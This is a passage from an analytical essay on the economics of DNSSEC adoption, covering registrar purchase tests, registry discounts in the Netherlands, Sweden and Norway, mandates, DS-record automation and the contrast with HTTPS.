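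The same argument continued in 2012 on a mailing list for DNS specialists. Michele Neylon of the registrar Blacknight wrote that registrars support products with commercial demand. Rubens (2012), who worked for an organisation that had accepted DS records for some years, agreed in principle but replied that "we need to ask questions customers understand". An owner who has never heard of a DS record will not request one, even if it would help. Chung and colleagues found that even among owners who used DNSSEC with an outside DNS operator such as Cloudflare, 40% did not complete the extra steps required. The model would count these owners as adopters, because they had apparently decided that DNSSEC was worth having.

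Ozment and Schechter also argued that a single registrar with DNSSEC would be enough, because customers can change registrars at relatively low cost. At least one registrar already offered it in 2006. The argument holds for an owner who wants DNSSEC and whose domain is still unsigned, but a signed domain is harder to move. CircleID (2011) reported a warning that mistakes in transferring DNSSEC records could make a domain unreachable. According to CircleID (2014), a safe transfer needs help from the registrar that is losing the customer. That registrar must import the new key information and pass it to the registry. After the transfer, it must also keep answering queries for at least twice the longest time that resolvers may store the domain's records. A registrar has little reason to do this for a departing customer.

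Signing therefore makes it harder to change registrars later, which the model does not account for. The argument also depends on owners caring enough about DNSSEC to change registrars for it. Most stay where they are, so their registrar's default determines whether their domains are signed, and some registrars completed DNSSEC setup only under top-level domains that rewarded them for it, according to APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017).

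### What later models confirm and correct

Most later research on the adoption of security protocols concerns routing. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share information about which addresses they can reach. Like the original DNS, BGP accepts false information. Secure versions add signatures, but these are of little use until many networks take part.

Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006) simulated this process in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*. They started with a small group of adopters, then repeatedly let other networks adopt if their immediate gain in security exceeded a fixed cost, until no more joined. They measured the gain as the drop in the probability that an attacker could divert a network's traffic. When the 25 best-connected networks adopted first, almost every other network followed if the cost was below 0.023 on this scale, and hardly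 any did if it was above. Every version of the simulation had a similarly sharp threshold, which supports the idea of a tipping point.

The simulation also contradicts Ozment and Schechter's simplifying assumption that it does not matter who adopts. The 25 best-connected networks could set off full adoption when the cost of adopting was much higher than US government or university networks could overcome, even when those groups were ten times larger. This casts doubt on a mandate for federal agencies as a starting point. *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg and Liu, 2012) explains why the number of adopters can mislead. Two networks can use a secure protocol together only if every network on some path between them has adopted it, so the benefit depends on the size of the connected group. A thousand scattered adopters may gain nothing from one another. In DNSSEC, a domain depends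 instead on adoption by the zones above it in the chain of trust.

Internet providers can have a commercial reason to adopt a secure protocol even if they don't care about security. Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, modelled providers that care only about the traffic their customers pay for. Networks with the secure protocol choose a secure route whenever two routes are otherwise equally good, so a provider that adopts can take traffic from a rival. In one simulation, the first adopters were five content companies, including Google and Facebook, and five large carriers. They made up less than 0.03% of all networks, but 85% of networks eventually adopted when the cost was no more than 5% of a provider's profit from customer traffic. Most of the adopters were small networks that received a simplified version from their provider. About a fifth of providers never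 adopted, because they faced no competition for their customers.

Once most rivals had also adopted, early adopters' traffic fell back to about where it had started, while providers that never adopted lost 13% of their traffic on average. Fear of falling behind can therefore sustain adoption after the original advantage has gone. This may matter for AI labs, which also compete for customers.

The network engineer Randy Bush objected to this model on a mailing list for network operators. In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, Bush (2011) wrote that carrying traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, so providers had usually tried to shed traffic rather than attract it. He expected networks to adopt the protocol for security itself. Goldberg (2011) replied that the paper had asked which strategy would spread the protocol to the most networks, and that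 answering this required some explanation of why a network would adopt it. If Bush is right about the economics, the 85% figure means little, but the result about a tipping point still holds, because Chan and colleagues found it among networks that cared only about security. *Architectural innovation* (2012) argues that the plan reduces the bootstrapping problem but does not remove it, because recruiting the first adopters still requires regulation or subsidies.

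*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) challenges the assumption that benefits never fall as adoption grows. Only 10% of the 100 network operators it surveyed would always prefer a secure route, while 41% would consider security only after cost and route length. Under the more popular policies, which rank security below cost, an attacker can lure a network away from a secure route by offering a false one that looks shorter or cheaper. When security ranked last, the new protocol added little to a simpler protection that networks were already introducing. When security ranked after cost but before length, the benefits remained well below those of ranking it first, even when half of all networks had adopted the protocol. Some networks fell victim to attacks that they would have escaped if nobody had adopted it, though adoption more often protected networks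 than exposed them.

Free riding can also stop adoption. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, studied protection against computer viruses. Perfect protection is worth buying when it costs less than the expected loss without it, which is the probability of infection multiplied by the damage. If an infection would cost 100 and protection costs 20, an owner who faces a 30% risk should buy it. But if enough others buy it first, the risk may fall to 15%, and protection is no longer worth buying.

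Lelarge (2012) states in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that one user's adoption may benefit others without making them more willing to adopt. Ozment and Schechter's model excludes this possibility by assuming that non-adopters get no benefit. That assumption seems roughly right for DNSSEC. A signature on one domain does not protect visitors to another, so a domain owner has little to gain from leaving signing to others.

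*Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values* (2024) proposes a new method for keeping resolvers' stored data up to date, but the method faces the same bootstrapping problem. The paper suggests that two large companies, Google and Cloudflare, which together had about half of the public resolver market in 2019, could start the process and give domain operators a compelling reason to follow. DNSSEC has already had this kind of help, since both companies' public resolvers validate it, but most domain owners have not adopted it.

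## What happened when researchers tried to buy DNSSEC from registrars

Ozment and Schechter expected domain owners to ask for DNSSEC and registrars to respond. In a 2017 study, Chung and colleagues tested whether registrars did respond. They bought domains from 20 leading registrars and tried to set up DNSSEC on each one. At nine of the 20, they found no way to do it. Finding this out required a purchase, because a DNS scan can show that a domain has no DS record but not whether its owner could have added one.

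### The purchases

The researchers began with the 31 companies whose servers answered for the most .com, .net and .org domains, just over half of the total. Nine of these companies only held unused names and filled them with advertisements. Two more, Cloudflare and DNSPod, ran servers for domains that other companies had sold. At each of the remaining 20, the researchers followed the same steps:

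1. They bought a .com domain, left it on the registrar's own servers and looked for a way to switch DNSSEC on. If they found none, they emailed the company.
2. Where they could switch it on, they checked that the keys, signatures and DS record were correct.
3. They moved the domain to a server of their own, which already had working keys and signatures, and tried to give the registrar the DS record.
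4. They submitted a DS record that did not match the domain's key, to see whether the registrar would notice.
5. Where a registrar took DS records by email, they sent one from an address that they had not used to register the domain.

They then compared the results with 21 months of daily scans, which ended in December 2016.

Only GoDaddy, NameCheap and OVH supported DNSSEC on their own servers, which is the easiest case because the registrar controls every step. Only NameCheap switched it on by default, and only on three of its six plans. Eleven registrars, including these three, accepted a DS record from customers who ran their own servers, eight through their websites and three by email. But only Amazon, Google and Rightside displayed a form for the record when a customer switched to outside servers. The British registrar 123-reg required a support ticket, and HostGator required customers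 to paste the record into a live chat with an agent.

According to CircleID's *DNSSEC Adoption* (2014), ICANN's 2013 contract required registrars to let owners add, remove and change DNSSEC keys, so it is surprising that nine registrars offered no way to do this. Some of the nine may have been resellers, which Chung and colleagues also call registrars but which do not need ICANN accreditation. Many ordinary customers evidently did not benefit from the requirement.

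### Wrong records and a stranger's domain

Of the eleven registrars that accepted DS records, only OVH and DreamHost rejected one that did not match the domain's key. Amazon asked for the key and computed the fingerprint itself, which prevented some mistakes, but a customer could still supply the wrong key. The other eight accepted arbitrary data, so a copying error would have made the domain unreachable for anyone using a validating resolver.

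Two of the three registrars that took records by email did not check that the message came from the owner. An attacker could have forged such an email and replaced the fingerprint, which would at least have made the domain unreachable for the same users. Chung and colleagues also tested the ten registrars with the most DNSSEC domains, and one accepted a new record from an email address unconnected to the account.

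During one live chat, a support agent installed the researchers' DS record on another customer's domain. The registrar corrected the mistake as soon as the researchers pointed it out, but until then that customer's site may have been unreachable for users with validating resolvers.

One registrar told the researchers that it refused DS records for outside servers because owners might paste the wrong one and make their domains unavailable. This could happen, but OVH and DreamHost had shown that an automatic check could catch such errors.

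### OVH against GoDaddy

OVH and GoDaddy both let customers choose whether to use DNSSEC. OVH offered it free, while GoDaddy sold it as part of a premium package for $35 a year. At the end of 2016, 25.9% of the domains on OVH's servers had full DNSSEC, compared with 0.02% of those on GoDaddy's.

In a summary published by APNIC, the study's lead author, Taejoong Chung, treats this gap as evidence that free support is important. Price probably mattered, but the two companies also had different customers, which could explain part of the gap. Even with OVH's free offer, about three quarters of its domains still had no DNSSEC.

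Changes within a single company are better evidence, because the customers stay largely the same. In March 2015 the Dutch company PCExtreme raised the share of its .com, .net and .org domains with DNSSEC from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days. The company must have made the decision for its customers, since so many of them would hardly have chosen DNSSEC in the same ten days.

Antagonist, another Dutch company, sold .com domains as a reseller. It switched partner registrars in December 2014 to support DNSSEC, but each domain could move only when its registration came up for renewal. Its share of domains with DNSSEC therefore rose gradually, for reasons unrelated to demand.

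*An End-to-End View of DNSSEC Ecosystem Management* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Swedish registrar Loopia had signed 131,726 .com, .net and .org domains, but only one had a DS record, which was invalid. When the researchers bought a .com domain from Loopia and left it on Loopia's servers, the company signed it but did not upload a DS record. Loopia did upload one when they moved the domain to an outside server and asked for it. Loopia could therefore upload DS records for .com domains, but it did so by default only for .se domains, whose registry had offered a discount for signed domains.

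### Why owners stopped halfway

Cloudflare began offering DNSSEC to all its customers in November 2015. By the end of 2016, 29,537 of its 1.56 million .com, .net and .org domains had keys, but 39% of those had no DS record. That percentage stayed about the same as the number of signed domains grew, so early problems with the service are unlikely to explain the missing records.

A more likely obstacle is that the owner has to take the DS record to the registrar. *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), from ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC), describes the difficulties. The owner must first learn that switching DNSSEC on at the DNS operator is not enough, and then find the right page on the operator's site. One operator's page displays six different values. The registrar's form may have one box or several, and may list the cryptographic algorithms by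 number or by name. Some registries require the key itself instead of its fingerprint, so operators often display both and leave the owner to work out which to use. Each domain has its own record, so an owner with many domains must repeat the task for each, even though the websites already work without DNSSEC.

SSAC describes the 40% as a failure rate, which may be too harsh. In the April 2025 scan by Misell and colleagues, domains whose owners had apparently switched DNSSEC off again made up 37% of Cloudflare's unlinked domains. Excluding those, about 25% of the Cloudflare domains with DNSSEC switched on were unfinished. The 2016 figure may also include such domains.

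In 2016 four companies, including Loopia, had together signed about 220,000 .com, .net and .org domains, but only 29 of those domains had DS records. Chung and colleagues' figures imply that these companies accounted for roughly two thirds of all signed domains without DS records, and Cloudflare for about 3%. Most partial deployment therefore resulted from company policy, and the owners may never have known that their domains were signed.

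### What a registrar stood to gain

DNSSEC earned registrars very little. Even if the owners of all 7,841 GoDaddy domains with fully deployed DNSSEC paid the full $35 a year, the income was about $274,000, less than one cent for each of the 37.7 million domains on its servers. A customer who gets DNSSEC from an outside operator may bring the registrar no extra income, but CircleID observed in 2014 that the registrar still has the administrative burden. Registries can add to this work by restricting the algorithms and key sizes they accept.

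DNSSEC failures also add to a registrar's support costs. An owner whose site disappears after a faulty update will probably call the company that sold the domain, whoever made the mistake. APNIC calls the manual procedures "error-prone, and support-intensive". A registrar that does not offer DNSSEC avoids those calls, and few customers are likely to leave because of it.

CircleID's *DNSSEC Update from ICANN 42 in Dakar* (2011) reported that 4,436 of roughly 100 million .com domains had signatures in October 2011, about six months after DNSSEC became available in .com. Only 1% of the registrars for France's .fr offered it. Most customers could not buy DNSSEC from their registrar, so the low uptake doesn't prove that they were indifferent.

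Chung and colleagues asked an administrator at one registrar why uptake was low and why DNSSEC was not on by default. The administrator gave three possible reasons. The registrar had chosen to list the free DNSSEC option among paid extras on its purchase page. Some customers believed that DNSSEC would cause trouble for visitors whose software did not support it. Lookups of signed domains could also take longer.

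A purchase test can show that obstacles exist. If specialists with a correct DS record could not get it installed, an ordinary owner would not have managed it either. The test cannot measure how many owners would adopt DNSSEC if the obstacles disappeared, and it gives only indirect evidence of registrars' motives. When the researchers asked three companies why they uploaded DS records for some top-level domains and not others, none gave a precise answer. The researchers are right to call many of their individual results "anecdotal", because one chat with one agent is weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes. The count of registrars with no DNSSEC option is more reliable because it does not depend on which agent answered.

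### How much had changed by 2025

Several companies that did not offer DNSSEC on their own servers in the 2017 study have since introduced it. The table combines that study's results with the April 2025 scan by Misell and colleagues. The 2016 shares cover .com, .net and .org, while the 2025 shares cover many more top-level domains, so small differences mean little.

| Company | Offer on its own servers in the 2017 study | Full DNSSEC, end of 2016 | Full DNSSEC, April 2025 |
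|---|---|---|---|
| OVH | Free, customer's choice | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| GoDaddy | $35 a year | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| NameCheap | Default on some plans | 0.59% | 1.2% |
| Google Domains | Limited trial | At most 0.24% | 45.3% |
| Amazon | None | 0% | 0.8% |
| Bluehost | None | 0% | 0.7% |

The count of three registrars out of 20 is therefore out of date, but the pattern has lasted. Only OVH and Google Domains, which sign by default, have high DNSSEC rates. OVH had not documented its policy change, so Misell and colleagues bought test domains to confirm it. They attribute the low rates elsewhere to companies treating DNSSEC as an advanced or premium feature, for which some customers must pay extra.

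More than half of the domains at OVH and Google Domains still have no DNSSEC. Misell and colleagues attribute this to owners who distrust DNSSEC and turn it off. Some domains may also have been registered before the registrars enabled it by default.

It is less clear whether registrars now check the DS records that customers submit. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (Rishith, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 follow-up to the purchase test. According to the paper, support had improved by then, but some registrars still accepted records without checking them.

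### Automating the DS record

CDS records, which registries can collect directly from a domain's zone, take the owner out of the process. Suppose that the operator of example.com wants to replace the domain's key-signing key:

1. The operator adds the new key to the zone and publishes its fingerprint in a CDS record. It signs this record with the old key.
2. The registry or registrar collects the CDS record. Most of those that do this scan all their domains, typically once a day. Under a standard from September 2025, the operator can instead send a notice that a new record is ready.
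3. The registry checks the signature, using the DS record that it already holds for the old key. Engineers call this principle "old signs new".
4. The registry also checks that all of the domain's servers give the same answer and that the domain would still pass validation with the new DS record. If any check fails, the old record stays.
5. The registry installs the new DS record. The operator retires the old key once resolvers' copies of the old DS record have expired.

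The order of changes to keys and DS records matters. Chung and colleagues found that in August 2016 a DNS operator changed the keys of more than 400 domains without changing their DS records, and that the mismatch lasted until the next day.

A domain that is new to DNSSEC has no trusted old key to sign the request. A 2024 standard, RFC 9615 (RFCs are the series in which internet engineers publish their standards), solves this with the operator's own domain, which already has DNSSEC. Suppose that example.com uses the servers ns1.example.net and ns2.example.org:

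1. The operator publishes the CDS record in example.com. It also publishes a copy under the name of each server, for example at _dsboot.example.com._signal.ns1.example.net.
2. The registry already has the names of the two servers on file, so it knows where to look for the copies.
3. The registry checks the signatures on the copies through the existing chains of trust for example.net and example.org. A forger could not produce these signatures.
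4. If all the copies match the record in example.com and the domain would pass validation, the registry installs the first DS record.

The owner only has to turn on DNSSEC at the operator. The method does not work if all of the domain's servers have names inside the domain, such as ns1.example.com, because no chain of trust leads to them yet.

Country registries that adopted automation made different choices about checks, notices and locked domains. In July 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published common rules in *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* (RFC 10026), by Sheng and Thomassen. The rules require the checks in step 4 of the key change for automated updates, whereas only two of the eleven registrars in 2017 caught a mismatched record. They also recommend that resolvers keep a new DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that operators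 can reverse mistakes quickly. Registries and registrars must still offer a manual way to update the record in case an operator loses its key.

Registrars keep some power to block automation, because a registry must not automatically install a domain's first DS record if it knows that the registrar gives the owner no way to turn DNSSEC off later. This rule protects owners from a fault they could not repair, but customers of the least cooperative registrars may get no benefit from automation.

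In 2017 Chung and colleagues knew of one registry, the Czech .cz, that collected CDS records. By August 2026 about ten country registries did, according to SSAC, and operators including Cloudflare and GoDaddy published them. Misell and colleagues found about 272,000 unlinked domains that were ready for the first-time method, almost all of them at Cloudflare. Linking them all now would increase the number of correctly signed domains by less than 2%, because most domains have no keys at all.

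Automation would bring a larger gain if it changed what operators do by default. OVH can sign a customer's domain without the customer's help partly because it is also the registrar. Cloudflare usually isn't the registrar for its customers' domains, and it had 26.5 million unsigned domains in the 2025 scan. If it could link them automatically and chose to do so, the scan's count of correctly signed domains would rise from 15.8 million to about 42 million.

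### Approval for .com

Much of that gain depends on .com, which has 159.4 million domains, or 42% of the world's total. In February 2026 APNIC reported that generic top-level domains, including .com, could not use automation without ICANN's approval. ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026), the standard contract for generic registries, requires ICANN's written consent before a registry can add a new service. Verisign has a separate contract for .com, but according to APNIC the same restriction applies there.

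APNIC attributed the delay to differences between the country registries' systems, which mattered because part of ICANN's job is to keep generic domains consistent with one another. SSAC reports that daily scans are feasible for several hundred million domains, so size was not the obstacle.

RFC 10026 supplied the missing common rules but did not remove the need for approval. On 31 August 2026, SSAC was still recommending that ICANN support registries that want automation, for instance with a fast-track procedure. SSAC can only advise, and some generic registries have so far only expressed interest.

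The contract restricts registries, however. A registrar can collect CDS records itself and send the resulting DS records to the registry through its usual channel, apparently without new approval from ICANN. In 2025 Misell and colleagues knew of only two registrars that had automated the first-time set-up, and one did not use the authenticated method.

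## Where uptake was high: discounts, mandates and pressure from browsers

At the end of 2016, 51.6% of domains under the Dutch .nl and 46.7% of those under the Swedish .se had DNSSEC keys, compared with 0.7% under .com, according to Chung and colleagues. All three top-level domains use the same protocol and depend on the same root key, so the design of DNSSEC cannot by itself explain the gap. One obvious difference is that the Dutch and Swedish registries had offered registrars a discount on signed domains, while the .com registry had not. But the discounts were not assigned at random, and the Dutch and Swedish markets differ from .com in other ways, so the discounts may not explain the whole gap.

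### How the discounts worked

SIDN, the .nl registry, saw low uptake as a bootstrapping problem, in which internet providers would validate signatures only once much of the zone was signed. SIDN considered awareness campaigns, subsidies, showcases such as large banking sites, and legislation. Its research arm, SIDN Labs (2016), later called the discount for registrars the most successful measure.

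SIDN, the Dutch registry, gave registrars a discount of €0.28 a year for each correctly signed domain, about 8% of the €3.40 it then charged. The Swedish discount was 10 kronor, or about $1.10. Both registries tested every signed domain daily for correct keys, signatures and DS records. Registrars with many faulty domains risked losing future discounts. SIDN's limit was 14 failures in six months.

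The sums mattered only to large companies. In 2017 the Dutch registrar TransIP ran about 597,000 signed .nl domains, according to *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018). At €0.28 each, they would have brought in about €167,000 a year. A registrar with 500 signed domains would have received €140, which would hardly pay for a day of an engineer's time. But a few large companies were enough to raise uptake, since fourteen operators ran more than 80% of the signed domains in .nl and three ran more than 80% of those in .se.

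The Dutch discount also went to registrars, which could sign all the domains they managed at once without having to persuade their customers. GoDaddy charged customers $35 for DNSSEC, so each one had to decide whether it was worth buying.

When Norway's registry, Norid, introduced DNSSEC at the end of 2014, it changed its contract to make clear that registrars could sign domains without the owners' consent, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*. It also paid for a two-day training course and added DNSSEC to the free software registrars used to access its systems. For two years it took 10% off the fee for any domain that stayed signed for a year. Within months of the launch, 54% of .no domains were signed, according to Norid (2017). The last payment, in December 2017, was 3 kroner per signed domain. The minimum payout was 200 kroner, so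 a registrar needed at least 67 signed domains to receive anything.

### What happened to the rates afterwards

The Norwegian rate did not fall when the payments stopped. It was 58% in November 2018, almost a year after the last payment, and Norid's chief executive, Hilde Thunem, later said it had stayed at about the original level. This suggests the main obstacle was the one-time effort of setting up DNSSEC. Once a registrar has automated signing, switching it off also takes work.

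Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the Swedish discount was still running in 2017, but the signing rate in .se has held steady. The Dutch scheme continues as part of the Registrar Scorecard, a set of rewards that SIDN introduced in 2015. By September 2024, 62% of .nl domains were signed, according to SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled*. The share had risen only ten percentage points in almost eight years. SIDN's *Annual Report 2025* describes further progress as slow, and SIDN plans to evaluate all its incentives in 2026.

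The widest comparison comes from *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Commission. The researchers queried 251 million domains in 2021 and checked whether the signatures were valid. The table compares their results with van Rijswijk-Deij's figures from 2018.

| Top-level domain | Signed, 2018 | Correctly signed, 2021 | Discount for registrars |
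|---|---|---|---|
| .cz (Czech Republic) | no figure | 59% | Yes |
| .se (Sweden) | 54% | 55% | Yes, though possibly ended by 2017 |
| .nl (Netherlands) | 53% | 51% | Yes, still running |
| .no (Norway) | 58% | 49% | Until December 2017 |
| .dk (Denmark) | 2% | 30% | Yes, by 2025 |
| .fi (Finland) | 1% | 3% | None reported |
| .com | 0.7% | 2.4% | None reported |

The apparent falls in .nl and .no are probably not real. Neither registry publishes its zone file, so Bayer and colleagues had to work from samples. SIDN's counts show .nl rising throughout.

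### Whether the discounts caused the gap

Bayer and colleagues call price incentives "the main driving factor" behind DNSSEC uptake because .cz, .se, .no and .nl all had such schemes. They did not test this against other explanations, although they mention several themselves. The Czech government had made DNSSEC part of its digital strategy, and the Czech registry gave registrars and internet providers technical help. The Dutch government also supported DNSSEC.

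The registries had close ties to the companies they were trying to influence. SIDN has had a formal agreement with the Dutch economics ministry since 2008 and consults an association of registrars on policy. The 25 largest registrars hold 83% of .nl domains, so SIDN can reach most of the market by talking to a few companies. Local expertise may also have helped, since Dutch developers wrote several of the most widely used DNSSEC programs and the Czech registry wrote others. Automation probably mattered less. The Czech registry was managing only about 50,000 signed domains through CDS records when Internetstiftelsen, the Swedish registry, decided to copy the method. Bayer and colleagues found 418,000 correctly signed .cz domains in their sample alone.

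Denmark and Finland are rich, well-connected neighbours of Sweden and Norway, but their signing rates in 2018 were only 2% and 1%, so Nordic technical skill was not enough for high uptake. The .nu domain belongs to the Pacific island of Niue, but the Swedish registry runs it, and 51% of the .nu domains in the 2021 study were correctly signed. This suggests that the registry's policies mattered more than Swedish government support, though it doesn't separate the effect of the discount from that of the registry's other work.

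Van Rijswijk-Deij and three colleagues used a better test. A discount per domain is worth much more to a large operator than to a small one, whereas government campaigns and training courses should reach both. They therefore compared the largest operators, which together ran 80% of the domains in each zone, with all the rest. In July 2017 the large operators had signed a much larger share of their domains than the small ones in .nl and .se, where the registries paid for signing, but not in .com, which had no discount. The shares were 62.9% and 8.5% in .nl, 62.8% and 4.8% in .se, and 0.8% and 1.0% in .com.

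However, the large operators in .com are mostly different companies from those in .nl, so it also helps to compare how one company behaved across several top-level domains. Like Loopia, the Dutch company KPN signed all its customers' domains but by default completed the chain of trust only for those under its home domain, .nl, where there was a discount. Both companies were resellers for .com, which makes DS records harder to handle, so money may not have been the only reason. The reseller explanation does not apply to the Swedish company Binero, which was a registrar for .com, .net, .org and .se. It had full DNSSEC on 92.9% of its .se domains and 37.8% of the others.

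Some companies signed nearly all their domains once they had built the system to do it. TransIP had full DNSSEC on 99% of its .com, .net and .org domains, although it got no discount for them. Operators with many signed .nl or .se domains held more than a third of all signed .com, .net and .org domains, although about half of the domains in that share lacked a DS record. The Dutch and Swedish discounts therefore raised the .com rate slightly too, so comparing .com with .nl and .se slightly understates the discounts' effect.

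SIDN has since repeated the experiment with another standard, security.txt, a file that gives an address for reporting a website's security flaws. The share of .nl websites with a valid file rose only from 1.5% at the start of 2023 to 2.7% at the start of 2025. SIDN then added a reward for it, and a year later the share was 12.9%. The reward is by far the most likely cause, because the registry, the registrars and the government were the same as before.

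Discounts have less effect where the domain's owner decides whether to sign. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) reported that most Dutch public-sector domains were signed, while banks had ignored DNSSEC almost completely. Banks were under the same registry and discount scheme, but a few cents a year per domain is hardly enough to interest a bank. The high rate among public bodies is presumably due more to government policy than to the discount.

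Cost may not be what stops most companies from using DNSSEC. *DNSSEC: Bridging the Trust Gap in the DNS Infrastructure* (Koetter, 2025) reports a survey of about 120 companies and other organisations, conducted in late 2024 by eco, the German internet industry association. Asked about reasons for not using DNSSEC, 44% named a lack of expertise, 16% saw no need and 14% mentioned cost. The survey was small and its respondents chose to take part, but it suggests that Norid's training course and software may have mattered as well as its money. A discount can also pay for expertise if the registrar is large enough to hire someone.

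The evidence suggests that discounts caused much of the gap, but only because large registrars could sign for all their customers. A similar discount of €0.28 on half of .com's 159.4 million domains would cost about €22 million a year.

The Dutch case is also some evidence against the idea that owners fail to sign because too few users validate. In 2019, 54% of .nl domains were signed, but only 22% of Dutch users had validating resolvers, below the European average of 25%, according to SIDN's *New incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE*. Registrars had signed without waiting for validation. Signing also did not quickly lead to validation, although SIDN's account of the bootstrapping problem implied that it would. KPN later switched validation on for all its broadband and mobile customers, which by SIDN's estimate covered 30% to 40% of Dutch users. In Norway, validation had already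 reached 75% by 2017, and Norid believed that the many signed domains had encouraged internet providers to validate.

### What the daily tests left out

SIDN Labs had warned in 2016 that money might come to outweigh quality. To check whether this had happened, Van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues compared the signed domains with guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. Large operators did fairly well on settings they had to choose only once, such as key length, but badly on a task that has to be repeated.

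Most of them used zone-signing keys of 1,024 bits, which are short enough that NIST recommends replacing them every 90 days. Among domains at large operators, only 8% in .nl and 6% in .se met the guidelines for replacing these keys. At small operators, which had little to gain from the discount, the shares were 39% and 43%. Over 90% of the domains that did not meet the guidelines kept the same key throughout the study, which lasted about 18 months for .nl and 14 for .se.

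The daily tests did not cover key replacement, so a registrar got the same discount whether or not it replaced its keys. Van Rijswijk-Deij suggested that smart operators avoid the complexity of replacing keys because nobody wants a DNSSEC emergency in the middle of the night. Small operators may also have been more motivated, since those who signed for almost no money presumably cared about security.

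One remedy was to tighten the conditions without making more work for operators. Newer elliptic-curve keys are shorter but much stronger, and van Rijswijk-Deij argued that operators could safely leave them in place for decades. SIDN now pays only for domains signed with secure, modern algorithms, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*. AI safety frameworks could have the same problem if labs got credit for publishing one and nobody checked whether they followed it.

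### Mandates

In August 2008, a few weeks after the Kaminsky patch, the White House budget office ordered that .gov be signed and gave federal agencies until December 2009 to sign their own domains. Many agencies missed the deadline. Koetter notes that the requirement still applies to US government offices with .gov domains. However, it did not start wider adoption in the United States. In 2021, only 1.8% of the .us domains that Bayer and colleagues tested were correctly signed. Ozment and Schechter had hoped a federal mandate would help carry DNSSEC past its tipping point, but this evidence suggests it did not.

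ICANN has imposed two duties by contract, with very different results. One requires the registry of every new generic top-level domain to sign its zone. Anyone can check this by looking for a DS record in the root, and ICANN publishes a daily report. By December 2020 every generic top-level domain was signed, including the older ones. The 126 top-level domains still unsigned in July 2021 all belonged to countries or territories.

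But this duty covers only the registry's own zone. In the 2021 study, 99.8% of domains under the new generic top-level domains .icu and .vip had no DNSSEC. IS3C's *To Deploy or Not to Deploy, That’s the Question*, a report from a coalition at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, cites support from over 90% of top-level domains as a sign of market adoption. That number mostly measures what registries have done and is little evidence of how many domain owners have adopted DNSSEC.

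The 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement places the other duty on registrars. They must pass a customer's DNSSEC keys on to the registry, but they don't have to sign anything. Compliance is also much harder for outsiders to check, because they have to buy from a registrar to find out what it offers. A registrar that ignores the rule will rarely get a complaint, because so few customers ask for DNSSEC.

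Denmark put a similar duty into law and made the registry enforce it. From 1 January 2021, the .dk registry had to ensure that all its registrars supported DNSSEC and offered signing to their customers. The share of signed .dk domains rose from 2% in 2018 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2021. The 2021 figure comes from a sample, but sampling error is unlikely to account for such a large rise. The registry may also have taken other steps in those years. The law did not require anyone to sign, and most domains remained unsigned. By 2025 the registry, Punktum dk, was also paying registrars under an agreement meant to increase the share of signed domains.

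### Why HTTPS spread

HTTPS shows that a voluntary security standard can spread almost everywhere. It encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and the site proves its identity with a certificate signed by an organisation that browsers trust. In 2006 HTTPS was largely confined to shops, banks and login pages. Chrome now loads well over 90% of pages through it, according to Google's published counts.

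HTTPS became much cheaper and easier to adopt. Site owners used to buy certificates, install them by hand and remember to renew them. In late 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began to issue free certificates to the public, with software that requests and renews them automatically. Browser makers also put pressure on sites that had not adopted HTTPS. Since July 2018 Chrome has shown visitors a "Not secure" label on every page without it. These changes came close together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the uptake of HTTPS.

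HTTPS also had an advantage from the start, because a site got nearly the full benefit even if no other site adopted it. Its visitors' browsers could already check certificates. The benefit of DNSSEC depends on visitors' resolvers, and even users who are protected see no difference. SIDN's article on the biggest internet services reports Huston's argument that this invisibility is an economic problem. A browser has no way to detect whether a resolver has validated an answer, so it has to check the site's identity itself anyway. HTTPS thus supplies part of the protection that DNSSEC was meant to provide, because if a forged DNS answer sends a visitor to the wrong server, that server will normally lack a valid certificate and the browser will show a warning.

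Browser makers could have encouraged DNSSEC adoption by supporting DANE, a system that publishes a site's or mail server's key in signed DNS records. Site owners could then have used DANE instead of buying a certificate. Dukhovni (2019), in *DNSSEC deployment incentives*, complained that browser makers preferred to "rail against" DNSSEC rather than help improve it. In the same discussion, Hallam-Baker (2019) argued that registrars had no interest in DANE because it would cost them money. Dukhovni replied that Let's Encrypt had already removed that obstacle by making certificates free. Hallam-Baker answered that free certificates had also removed the incentive to use DANE to avoid buying one. The success of HTTPS had therefore removed one benefit that might have drawn site owners to DNSSEC.

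DANE has done better in email, where SIDN began to reward it in 2019. The number of .nl domains with DANE for mail rose from 750,000 at the start of 2021 to 1.26 million at the start of 2024. It then fell to 1.05 million by the start of 2026, but SIDN's annual report describes the adoption of such standards as stable. Early gains from a reward are therefore not always permanent, though DNSSEC in Norway has not lost ground.

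Large mailbox providers have power over senders, much as browser makers do over websites. Koetter observes that SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards against forged email, became widespread only after these providers made them mandatory. Google and Yahoo began to require them from bulk senders in February 2024. The number of .nl domains with all three grew by less than 1% in 2023 and by 13% in 2024. SIDN also rewards these standards, so the new rules may not be the only cause of this growth. No company with comparable power refuses to deal with domains that lack DNSSEC signatures.

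## Outages, and the dispute over whether DNSSEC is worth its risk

Since no powerful company insists on signatures, most domain owners can decide whether to adopt DNSSEC by weighing its protection against the risk of an outage. On 5 May 2026, a routine key change at DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de, left people with validating resolvers unable to reach .de websites for about three hours. Many of the owners who lost visitors had never adopted DNSSEC.

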